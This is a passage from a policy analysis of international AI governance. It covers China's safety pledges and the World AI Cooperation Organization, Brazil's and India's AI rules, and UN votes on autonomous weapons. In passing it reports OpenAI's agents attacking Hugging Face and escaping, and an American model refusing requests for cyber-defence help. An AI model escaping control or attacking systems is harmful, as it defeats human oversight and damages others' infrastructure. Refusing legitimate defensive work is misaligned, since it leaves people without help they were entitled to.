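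The pledges required little and earned some credit abroad. China Daily reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report had highlighted the 17 companies' commitments. Companies outside China have also made promises that commit them to little. Mistral signed at Seoul and came last in the index, and the leading American companies are rewriting their most demanding promises.

Chinese participation has had some effect, though more on people than on texts. Singer and colleagues found that including Chinese experts at Bletchley helped to make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, and the experts went on to build CnAISDA. Voluntary pledges can also lead to law. Singer wrote that a pledge the same industry alliance drew up in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. After two years, the safety pledge has not led to comparable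 rules on frontier risk, but the earlier rules also took a couple of years to arrive.

Signing a pledge does not reliably predict what a Chinese company does. Z.ai signed pledges in Seoul and in China but published no framework. DeepSeek did not sign the 2025 pledge but later paid for an independent test of one of its models. For the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests. The two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The assessment came out on 26 November, more than three months after the model if "0813" is a release date, as in earlier DeepSeek names. "Systemic risk" is a legal term in the European Union, so DeepSeek may have had European customers in mind more than any pledge.

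In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Z.ai was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages instead of all at once. A company that does this for safety reasons gives up some early users to competitors, which is better evidence of its commitment to safety than signing a pledge. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Chinese ones have visibly led any Chinese signatory to make such a sacrifice.

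## China as a leading AI power and as champion of developing countries

China speaks at the UN for countries that are behind in AI, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai build some of the best models in the world. A rule that protected the leaders in AI could therefore protect Chinese companies too. China's diplomats reply that China shares its technology. The strength of that reply depends largely on what China shares and on what terms.

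### How far ahead China is

China is well behind the United States in AI computing power but ahead of every other country. According to the UN Scientific Panel, the United States has five times as much computing power as China in the largest known AI clusters, and China has 50% more than all other countries combined. The American lead in models is smaller. In 2025, Chinese institutions produced about 60% as many notable models as American institutions, and nearly three times as many as the rest of the world combined.

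China looks weakest when measured by how much people use its models. RAND's count of website visits for August 2025 gave Chinese models only about 6%, against 93% for American ones. But that count is more than a year old, and it misses much of the use of models that China gives away. For example, it would not include a hospital in Lusaka that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own server.

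The count also predates Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) ranked the model third on the Vals Index of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's, and noted that it costs much less to run than the leading American models. Graylin and colleagues reported that Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, partly because few Chinese customers pay for text chatbots.

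China is still a latecomer in chips. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the best, and that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia chips, which they access through partners outside China. So China can truthfully complain that it depends on foreign hardware, even as other countries start to depend on its models.

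### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the most valuable thing China offers. When Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models in June 2026, foreign customers could do nothing about it. Moonshot can't cut off anyone who has already downloaded Kimi K3. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, an American proprietary model refused requests to help with cyber defence, Graylin and colleagues reported, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2.

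Running a large model is far cheaper than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and would fit on one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so a poor country's university could buy one with a small part of what the proposed UN fund might provide. Serving millions of people would take many more servers, and most governments would rent them from a foreign cloud company. The civil society coalitions said in their July statement, which Lean quoted, that even open-source models often depend on "closed/proprietary infrastructure systems" for hosting and distribution.

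Chinese companies may not be able to afford to keep releasing open models. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero argued that companies can't charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can download, so Chinese companies achieve a great deal technically but earn almost no visible profit. Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that keeping models closed was a business decision and that the government had not pressed them to do it.

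China's official language on open-source AI would allow its companies to stop releasing open models. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* in Shanghai, published by Jiemian (2026), calls on countries to encourage open-source development "in a responsible manner" and to "respect the independent choices of enterprises". Moonshot, for example, could keep its next model closed without contradicting either phrase.

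### Training places and the Group of Friends

China also offers training, much of it through the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of UN missions that China and Zambia lead. In May 2026 Fu Cong told its members that in two years the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 participants from member states, according to *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026). Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports that more than 50 countries and international organisations sent representatives to the May meeting. They praised the group and asked for practical measures.

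President Xi Jinping went much further in Shanghai in July, promising 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and cooperation centres with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union. Even so, the training places would average seven or eight people a year for each member of the Group of 77, which could improve a small regulator but wouldn't staff a national AI industry.

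Recipients may need computing power more than training. According to China Daily (2026), Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission said two weeks later that most African countries were held back by a lack of computing power, not of ambition or talent. He therefore thought China's undertakings on access to computing infrastructure were "of real consequence". China has given far more detail about the training places than about the computing power.

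### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 Shanghai conference. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Ishaq Dar signed for Pakistan, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Ten weeks later, he warned the Security Council about gatekeeping.

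Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) recorded. By November China counted 38 founding members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) listed the first 37:

| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
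| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

The United States, Britain, Japan and every EU country stayed out. India also stayed out, as did many of the developing countries that complain most about exclusion, including Nigeria, Bangladesh, Barbados and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Thailand's prime minister attended the conference, but Thailand isn't on the list. The list includes only 13 of Africa's 54 countries, one more than signed India's summit declaration in February.

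India's World, an Indian foreign affairs publication, saw geopolitical divisions over AI governance in this membership. The absence of Western countries fits that view, but members haven't all sided with China on frontier risk. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan joined WAICO in July, then in September supported the Finnish and Norwegian appeal to control frontier models, which China did not support. They evidently want both Chinese technology and frontier rules.

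Magliveras (2026), a law professor, reviewed the agreement article by article. A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of its members and first seeks consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting.

Magliveras describes no veto for China. If all 38 founding members ratified the agreement, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could then be enough to pass a decision that China opposed. If all 38 were present, China would need 12 allies to block a decision. China has greater formal power in the Security Council than in this organization, but small states that hope for Chinese chips or training may be reluctant to vote against the host.

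The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and with three members the quorum would be two. China's legislature approved it first, according to Xinhua's 9 November report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Magliveras warned that a tiny group could run the Organization if other signatories are slow to follow.

China could gain more influence through funding than through its vote. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council bases on the Universal Postal Union's system, which has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the poorest countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development. WAICO can earn revenue from projects. It can also accept donations from outside governments, companies and individuals if the Council agrees and the donation doesn't distort WAICO's purposes, so a Chinese cloud company could pay for much of its work.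 China has not published a budget or said how much it will contribute.

On safety, members agree to address AI risks collectively and to promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". They also plan to align their governance rules and technical standards, but only for civilian AI. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding rules. But the organisers have been assuring governments that membership will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or stop it from working with others, according to Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), which relayed state television. The functions Magliveras lists do not include testing frontier models or stopping their release.

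The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference uses stronger language, asking leading AI companies worldwide to "advance R&D with prudence", ensure the safe deployment of frontier models and guard against systemic risks. China could have put those requests into WAICO's agreement as duties on members to supervise their own companies, but they appear only in the non-binding statement.

China presents WAICO as a complement to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called WAICO a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Both descriptions are fair. The agreement commits WAICO to promoting convergence with the UN process, but its members will make decisions in Shanghai, where most UN members have no vote. Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, so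 WAICO is less exclusive than the groups China criticises.

### Draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne described the draft that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that its aims included preventing misuse. ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

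The controls would cover putting a restricted model on servers abroad, but not using it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Malaysian bank could rent access to the model from China without a licence, while the developer might need one to install it in Kuala Lumpur. The distinction makes some sense for safety, because a developer can watch for misuse of a model it hosts, but it also favours renting, which leaves the customer more dependent on the developer.

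The exemption protects people who already use Chinese open models. It offers less assurance about the next generation, which the government could restrict before release. Graylin and colleagues noted that Reuters and the Financial Times had reported in July that officials were considering limits on overseas access to China's most capable models. Graylin suggested that the laboratories might not know about these discussions, that officials might disagree, or that officials might be considering something narrower than closing models in general. The October draft best fits the last explanation.

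China's draft resembles the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, since withdrawn, which restricted exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models but not of published parameters. China can defend its version as a way to prevent misuse, but American officials defend their own controls in the same way. If China insists that governments shouldn't overstretch the concept of national security, it needs to say which harm restricting each item on its list would prevent.

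### Talks between the two leaders

China has also begun to discuss AI rules bilaterally with the United States. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government included it in a written statement after the talks.

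Fu told the Security Council in 2024 that a handful of countries should not determine AI's global governance, an objection that also applies to rules set by China and the United States alone. A private channel for the two governments to warn each other about escaped AI agents would not impose rules on Kenya or Brazil, and it could make both countries safer. But China would contradict itself if it agreed limits with Washington and then presented them to everyone else as settled. The two governments could reduce that worry by giving their incident reports to the UN's Scientific Panel.

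### Less dependence or another supplier

At the UN briefing where Jeres spoke, Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, welcomed WAICO and set a demanding standard for it. He said developing countries need not only finished AI products but also the data, computing power, models, tools and technical support to develop and adapt AI themselves. Downloadable models meet part of that standard, but a subscription to a Chinese chatbot doesn't, even if it is cheap.

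American critics expect a worse outcome. In *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin argued that China's models, training, standards and infrastructure could together create a more consequential trap than the debts from its Belt and Road loans. The comparison is shaky, since many researchers who study those loans reject the idea that China designed them as traps. A model that a country can keep and alter also gives its maker less leverage than a debt does. The argument is stronger for data centres and hosted services, where changing supplier is expensive.

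Analysts also disagree about whether China's influence will come through rules or products. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) argues that Beijing is moving from infrastructure and technical standards towards a wider effort to recast the norms and institutions of AI governance. Michael Caster of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that WAICO could normalise state control of information, as officials train there and then promote elsewhere what they have learned. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thought WAICO mostly packaged China's existing bilateral projects, and that norms were more likely to spread through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. She added that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, so WAICO could do some good by encouraging stricter tests.

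Graylin thought the sceptics were right about China's intentions, but that WAICO's programme closely matched the UN's proposed fund. He recommended that other countries take part in WAICO as observers instead of boycotting it. A second supplier helps a government in Lusaka or Islamabad even if neither supplier is generous, because each could lose the customer to the other. This benefit disappears if a Chinese-funded data centre will run only Chinese models.

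WAICO's first budget will show how much members depend on the host. If China or Chinese companies provide most of the money and can withdraw it each year, the voting rules won't matter much. Multi-year contributions that the Council can spend as it chooses would give the other members real control. WAICO's first contested vote will also help show how much control they have, especially if China loses and continues its funding.

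Researchers can check China's openness by measuring how long Chinese companies sell access to their best models before publishing the parameters. If the delay stays at a few weeks as models improve, China will be giving away models close to the frontier, but if it grows to a year or more, developing countries will be getting older models while the best ones stay on Chinese servers. A longer delay could also be a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, so the company or ministry should publish the test results that justify it. Members of WAICO could ask to run those tests themselves.

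## AI laws in Brazil, India and other developing states set against their UN positions

China enforces strict AI rules at home while objecting at the UN to rules that a few countries write for everyone. Among other developing states, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed general AI laws, India has decided it doesn't need one, and Brazil has been working on a bill since 2023. Hardly any of this lawmaking deals directly with catastrophic risk, even in countries that have asked for international limits on frontier models.

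### Brazil's risk tiers

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced bill 2338 in 2023, after a committee of jurists had worked on it for a year. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes the version that reached the full Senate. Zanatta and Rielli's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, had contributed to the jurists' draft and wanted the bill to pass, but the paper lists what the bill had lost.

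The bill sorts AI systems by how people use them. It would ban autonomous weapons and the uses with the most serious risks, such as manipulating people into harming themselves, predicting crimes from someone's personality, and scoring citizens on their social behaviour to decide who gets public services. It would also ban live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, catch escaped defendants or investigate crimes that aren't minor, so police could still use it fairly often.

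High-risk uses, including hiring, school admissions, medical diagnosis, welfare decisions and the running of water and electricity networks, would be legal with conditions. The company responsible would have to assess the system's effects on people's rights before putting it on the market. Someone whose welfare claim an algorithm rejected could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a person review it. Regulators could add new uses to the high-risk list.

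Business groups got some of the bill's terms softened. Senator Gomes, who was in charge of the text, explained in his report, *Complementação de Voto*, that companies' preliminary assessment of their own risk level was now a good practice rather than an obligation. According to Zanatta and Rielli, he also removed rules on mass layoffs at the request of the national industry confederation.

### What Brazil would ask of the most powerful models

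The bill has separate duties for general-purpose and generative systems, but only for those with "systemic risk", which Zanatta and Rielli summarised as the risk of significant harm to individual and social fundamental rights. An AI-aided epidemic would surely count, since it would kill people. But the definition doesn't specify which abilities make a model dangerous, so regulators would have to determine that.

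The developer of such a system would have to document its tests and any risks it couldn't remove. Gomes also added a requirement for technical documentation and clear instructions, so that companies building on the system can understand how it works. These duties are closer to record-keeping than to making the model safe. Article 31 of an earlier draft would have made developers of generative AI take steps to identify, analyse and reduce foreseeable risks before commercial release, but Gomes cut it at the opposition's request, Brasil de Fato reported.

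The bill's coverage of frontier risk is also limited because it would not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, although consumer, environmental and data protection laws still would. If a São Paulo laboratory's AI agents escaped, as OpenAI's did, most of the bill would probably not apply.

The bill's ban is also limited in how it treats misuse, because it covers systems that instigate or induce harmful behaviour. Zanatta and Rielli thought it would forbid anyone to market an app that helps young people make harmful chemicals from cleaning products, which is a small-scale version of the danger that worries supporters of frontier-risk rules. But it wouldn't cover a general chatbot that answers a determined terrorist's questions, because the chatbot hasn't induced him to act.

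Still, Brazil's bill contains more on powerful models than most developing countries' laws do. It would require companies to report serious incidents, which Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman both asked for at the Security Council. It would also give start-ups and small companies priority access to supervised test environments, where regulators can relax some rules for a time. Brazil included this practical response to the entrenchment charge without waiting for the UN.

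### Enforcement and the delay in the Chamber

Brazil's data protection agency would coordinate a network of existing regulators, including those for telecoms, medicines, aviation and banking. Zanatta and Rielli contrasted this with a centralised European model, though the European Union also leaves most high-risk systems to national authorities. The network suits medical devices and credit scores, but a frontier model belongs to no single sector. The data protection agency would therefore probably have to supervise it, and would need to hire people who can test for biological misuse.

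FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?* puts the maximum fine at 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of annual revenue. Regulators could also suspend a system, which would be a greater threat to a large company than a $9 million fine.

Brazil's Senate approved the AI bill on 10 December 2024. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) calls the vote unanimous, but the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators as opposed. The Senate sent the text to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, where it has remained.

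One obstacle was that Brazil's constitution lets only the executive propose laws that create administrative bodies, so the government had to introduce a separate bill on the network of regulators in December 2025, as Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* explains. That bill would also create a Brazilian Council for AI, according to IAB Nacional's *Indicacao no 121 2025 Mensagem 1.845 da Presidencia da Republica* (2025).

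The other obstacles were political. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had planned a final vote for 27 May 2026, but it did not take place. In June he said that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Any significant change by the Chamber sends the bill back to the Senate. According to Bitencourt (2026), in *Marco Legal da IA deve avançar no Congresso após eleições*, Motta saw no point in hurrying while President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and the Senate's president were on bad terms. By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). On 1 October, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026) counted 37 other proposals attached to the bill.

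Brazil's AI bill was still stuck in late November. In the newspaper column *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, Leitão (2026) blamed a group of deputies allied with the large technology platforms. According to Leitão, the platforms' strategy was to delay the vote as long as possible, then empty the text and leave its difficult subjects to later regulation. If this one columnist's account is right, established companies are fighting a developing country's AI law, which counts against the idea that incumbents welcome regulation because it keeps rivals out. However, the platforms seem to object mainly to the risk tiers and to paying for copyrighted material, and a company could dislike both and still favour tests for frontier models.

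The bill should survive the change of legislature in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules exempt Senate bills from being shelved. Brazil already has some narrower rules. Since August 2026, for example, the federal medical council has barred AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly, TozziniFreire reported. The data protection agency is also supervising trials by three companies, one of which works on the security of autonomous agents.

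### Brazil at the UN and in BRICS

Lula told the General Assembly in September 2024 that AI needed intergovernmental governance in which every state has a seat. A year later he said Brazil was counting on multilateral governance to reduce AI's risks. He objects to who writes the rules, not to regulation itself, so his government can support a strict law at home without contradicting his position at the UN.

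Brazil also hosted the summit in Rio de Janeiro where the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance on 6 July 2025. They called for global governance that puts the UN at its centre, respects each state's sovereign laws and helps developing countries build capacity. The statement is not binding, and its emphasis on sovereign laws also lets governments with very different domestic rules sign it. Neither Brazil's bill, which would ban social scoring by public authorities and protect people from discrimination by algorithms, nor China's requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values" conflicts with the statement.

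Brazil's bill matches the BRICS text most closely on payment. The BRICS leaders wanted protection against excessive data collection and ways to pay fairly for what AI companies use. Under the Brazilian bill, a company that trains a commercial model on copyrighted songs or news articles would have to pay the rights holders, provided they live in Brazil. India is considering a similar requirement. In December 2025 a committee under its commerce ministry proposed giving AI companies an automatic licence to train on copyrighted work in return for royalties.

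These proposals would make foreign AI companies share some of their revenue with people in the countries whose work they use. They address the complaint about extraction more directly than anything the UN has agreed to, but they would not reduce the risk of a model helping someone make a virus.

### India's guidelines and its binding rules

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, who now sits on the UN's Scientific Panel, led the committee that drafted them. The committee concluded that India didn't need a separate AI law at that stage, because existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer rights and crime, could deal with many of the risks. The guidelines' seven principles include "innovation over restraint".

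India's guidelines mention loss of control, along with malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. They recommend a national database of AI incidents and a governance group to coordinate ministries. But they are voluntary, so they would not require an Indian company that trained a frontier model to test it for dangerous abilities.

India's government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute is a network of universities and research bodies rather than a regulator. It can develop tests and advise ministries, and under the guidelines it should also assess risks, but it can't stop the release of a model. Its usefulness in addressing risks from frontier models will depend on whether companies voluntarily give it access to them.

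India has been much stricter about synthetic media. Rules in force since 20 February 2026 require platforms to make sure AI-generated images, sound and video carry clear labels. Large platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. When a court or the government orders a platform to remove unlawful content, the platform has three hours to comply, down from 36. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

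In March 2024 India came close to generally requiring approval before AI models were released, when the IT ministry told platforms to get the government's permission before offering undertested or unreliable models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. The guidelines therefore seem to reflect a judgment that broad licensing would cost Indian companies too much, while deepfakes were already causing enough trouble to justify binding rules. They don't reflect a long-standing belief that the state should keep out of AI.

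All this is consistent with India's defence of national choice at the UN. India falls short, however, on the guardrails that S. Jaishankar said in September 2026 he favoured. Its binding rules cover a faked video of a politician but not an AI system that evades its operators, a danger listed in its own guidelines.

### Other developing states

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The law classifies systems as high, medium or low risk. High-risk systems are those that could cause significant harm to life, health, rights or national security. A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the required standards before anyone uses it, and officials can order a company to suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident. A frontier model could count as high risk, but the classification depends mainly on a system's use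 and likely effects, so a very capable model doesn't automatically face stricter tests.

Kazakhstan's president signed a similar law in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It bans manipulative systems and social scoring, requires labels on synthetic content, and sets stricter rules for systems whose failure would do more damage.

African governments have mostly written AI strategies rather than laws. Kenya published a strategy in March 2025 that runs to 2030, and South Africa has issued policy documents but has no general AI law. Nigeria has gone further. A digital economy bill before its National Assembly in early 2026 would let regulators demand information about high-risk AI systems and stop unsafe ones. The bill is further evidence that Vice President Kashim Shettima's remark about "paranoia" was meant for investors.

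A country without an AI law can still act against an AI company. In August 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman that scans people's irises to prove they are human. In May 2025 a Kenyan court used the country's data protection law to order Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected. But privacy law covers only some of the harms a frontier model might cause.

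| Country | Position at the UN | Domestic instrument | Binding? | Frontier provisions | Enforcement body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | UN-led governance with a seat for every state | Bill 2338/2023 | No, still in the Chamber | Documentation duties for systems with "systemic risk" | Data protection agency with sector regulators, if the bill passes |
| India | Each country chooses its own models and rules | 2025 guidelines; 2026 rules on synthetic media | Guidelines no, media rules yes | Guidelines mention loss of control | IT ministry, for the media rules |
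| Vietnam | Group of 77 position on capacity and policy space | 2025 AI law | Yes | No separate tier based on capabilities | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Kazakhstan | Supports the appeal on frontier models | 2025 AI law | Yes | No separate tier based on capabilities | Ministry of AI and Digital Development |
| Nigeria | Rejects "paranoia" about AI | Digital economy bill | No, before parliament in early 2026 | None specific to frontier models | Existing regulators, if the bill passes |
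| Kenya | Supports the appeal on frontier models | 2025–2030 strategy | No | No binding ones | None for AI in general |
| South Africa | Supports the appeal and wants a stake in the rules | Policy documents | No | No binding ones | None for AI in general |
| Argentina | No preemptive regulation | No general AI law | No | No binding ones | None for AI in general |

The frontier column is empty partly because these countries can sensibly leave frontier rules to others. None of them has a company at the frontier, so a Kenyan rule on training runs would apply to no one. Their regulators have more use for rules on lending apps and fake videos. But a country that imports its models could ask for evidence that they are safe. Brazil has more than 200 million people, and most AI companies would rather hand over their test results than lose that market. Brazil's AI bill could require foreign developers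 to submit the results of tests they already run for the European Union, which would create little extra work for anyone.

### Resistance to outside rules or imitation of Europe

One explanation for these differences is that developing states resist rules that others write without them, rather than regulation itself. This fits Brazil and Vietnam, and India for the most part. A broader version, that they resist all outside rules, fits China best, and Nigeria reasonably well if its bill becomes law. It fits Vietnam less well, because Vietnam supports the Group of 77's call for policy space but also hosted the signing of the UN's cybercrime treaty in October 2025, so it has no general objection to rules made abroad. Nor does it fit Brazil, which actively wants rules from the UN.

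Another explanation is that developing countries copy European law under trade pressure. There is good evidence of copying in Brazil. Covington's *Key votes expected on Brazil's artificial intelligence legal framework* (2024) says the bill follows the EU's AI Act, and Oliveira's *Emenda Nº (ao PL 2338/2023)*, a senator's proposed amendment, also notes the similarities. The bill's risk tiers and the term "systemic risk" both have European counterparts. Vietnam and Kazakhstan also use tiers, and Kazakhstan's bans resemble Europe's.

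However, Brazil copied the European Union's law only in part. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order. The model's developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Brazil's senators adopted the term "systemic risk" without the threshold and dropped the article on reducing risks. They also added payment for copyright holders, which the European law doesn't require.

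The evidence of pressure is much weaker. Brazil's jurists did their work while the AI Act was still a draft. The Act also doesn't reward imitation the way European data protection law does, where the European Commission can allow personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. A Brazilian company that sells a hiring tool in Germany must follow the Act whatever Brazil's own law says, although similar rules at home would save it some work. India is the best counterexample, because it concluded talks on a trade agreement with the European Union in January 2026, two months after deciding that it didn't need an AI law.

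The trade pressure Brazil has publicly faced comes from Washington and pushes the other way. Leitão reported that twenty Republican members of Congress had asked the White House to make a Brazilian bill on competition among digital platforms a priority in trade talks. Donald Trump had also threatened a 100% tariff on countries that tax American digital services. On 1 December, *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) described this pressure as growing. The pressure concerns competition and taxes rather than bill 2338, but deputies may not clearly separate these issues when deciding whether to antagonise American technology companies.

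Neither explanation fits Kenya and South Africa. They haven't copied Europe, and they supported international control of frontier models before passing any general AI law of their own, so they seem more willing to accept outside rules than to write domestic ones. A likely reason is limited capacity. A government with few AI specialists can sign an appeal quickly, but a law needs a regulator with staff and a budget.

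Argentina also fits neither explanation, but for a different reason. President Javier Milei opposes rules from both the UN and his own government. Kazakhstan is a partial exception. It may have borrowed from Europe, but nothing suggests that Europe forced it to, and it supports both frontier AI rules abroad and regulation at home.

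## Support for binding limits on autonomous weapons

Most developing countries have no binding domestic rules on the most powerful AI models, but many have spent years asking for a treaty to restrict lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action. For example, a soldier might send a drone over a valley, and the drone would then select which vehicle to hit. Brazil and Pakistan are among the most active supporters of a treaty, and both also object when a few countries or companies decide how the world governs AI. Their support for a treaty suggests that they don't oppose binding limits on advanced technology in general.

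### The Geneva and New York tracks

Governments discuss these weapons in two places. In Geneva they meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal, and Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly used this rule to prevent treaty negotiations. About a third of UN member states, including Egypt, have not joined the convention and have no say in its decisions.

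The General Assembly in New York can adopt resolutions over a country's objection, but they are only recommendations. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly votes on them again in December.

| Resolution | Final vote (for, against, abstaining) | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
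| 79/62, December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 80/57, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | The Geneva parties should work towards finishing the elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiation" |

The majorities are large partly because the requests are mild. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, called the 2025 resolution extremely disappointing because it didn't reflect most governments' wish to start negotiating. The resolution's sponsors also didn't order another round of the New York consultations, which 96 states had attended that May. The next resolution won 163 votes in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

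The First Committee's votes show the positions of the main countries in this dispute. Computer Weekly listed the countries that voted against or abstained in 2023, and the United Nations published the full roll call for 2025.

| Country | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | For | For, as a co-sponsor |
| Pakistan | For | For |
| South Africa | For | For |
| India | Against | For |
| China | Abstained | Abstained |
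| United States | For | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |

In 2024 Russia was one of three countries to vote no, and the United States still voted yes. Russia had argued in 2023 that the sponsors were trying to undermine the Geneva convention, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023*.

The United States also changed sides on a broader resolution about military AI, supporting it in 2024 and opposing it in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation as warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". American officials make nearly the same objection to international rules on commercial AI. The committee approved the resolution by 163 votes to 5, and its sponsors included Brazil, Kenya, Pakistan and Nigeria. Nigeria's vice president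 dismissed "paranoia" about AI the following year.

### India's resistance to a new treaty

India has argued for years that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be premature, that existing humanitarian law applies to them, and that Geneva is the right place to discuss them. India voted for the 2025 text, but that doesn't mean it has changed its mind. The roll call shows that it abstained on at least two of the text's paragraphs, including one that the United States and Russia opposed. The sponsors had also moved towards India's position by supporting the work in Geneva and not ordering new talks in New York.

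India has practical reasons to avoid binding limits on autonomous weapons. It has tense borders with China and Pakistan, and it is developing its own military drones. The consensus rule at the Geneva talks lets it block any treaty it opposes.

India's arguments about forums are less consistent. In September 2025, its representative told the Security Council that arms control belonged in inclusive forums such as the General Assembly, but two years earlier India had opposed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

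### China's narrow ban

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon would have all of these features:

- it is lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task
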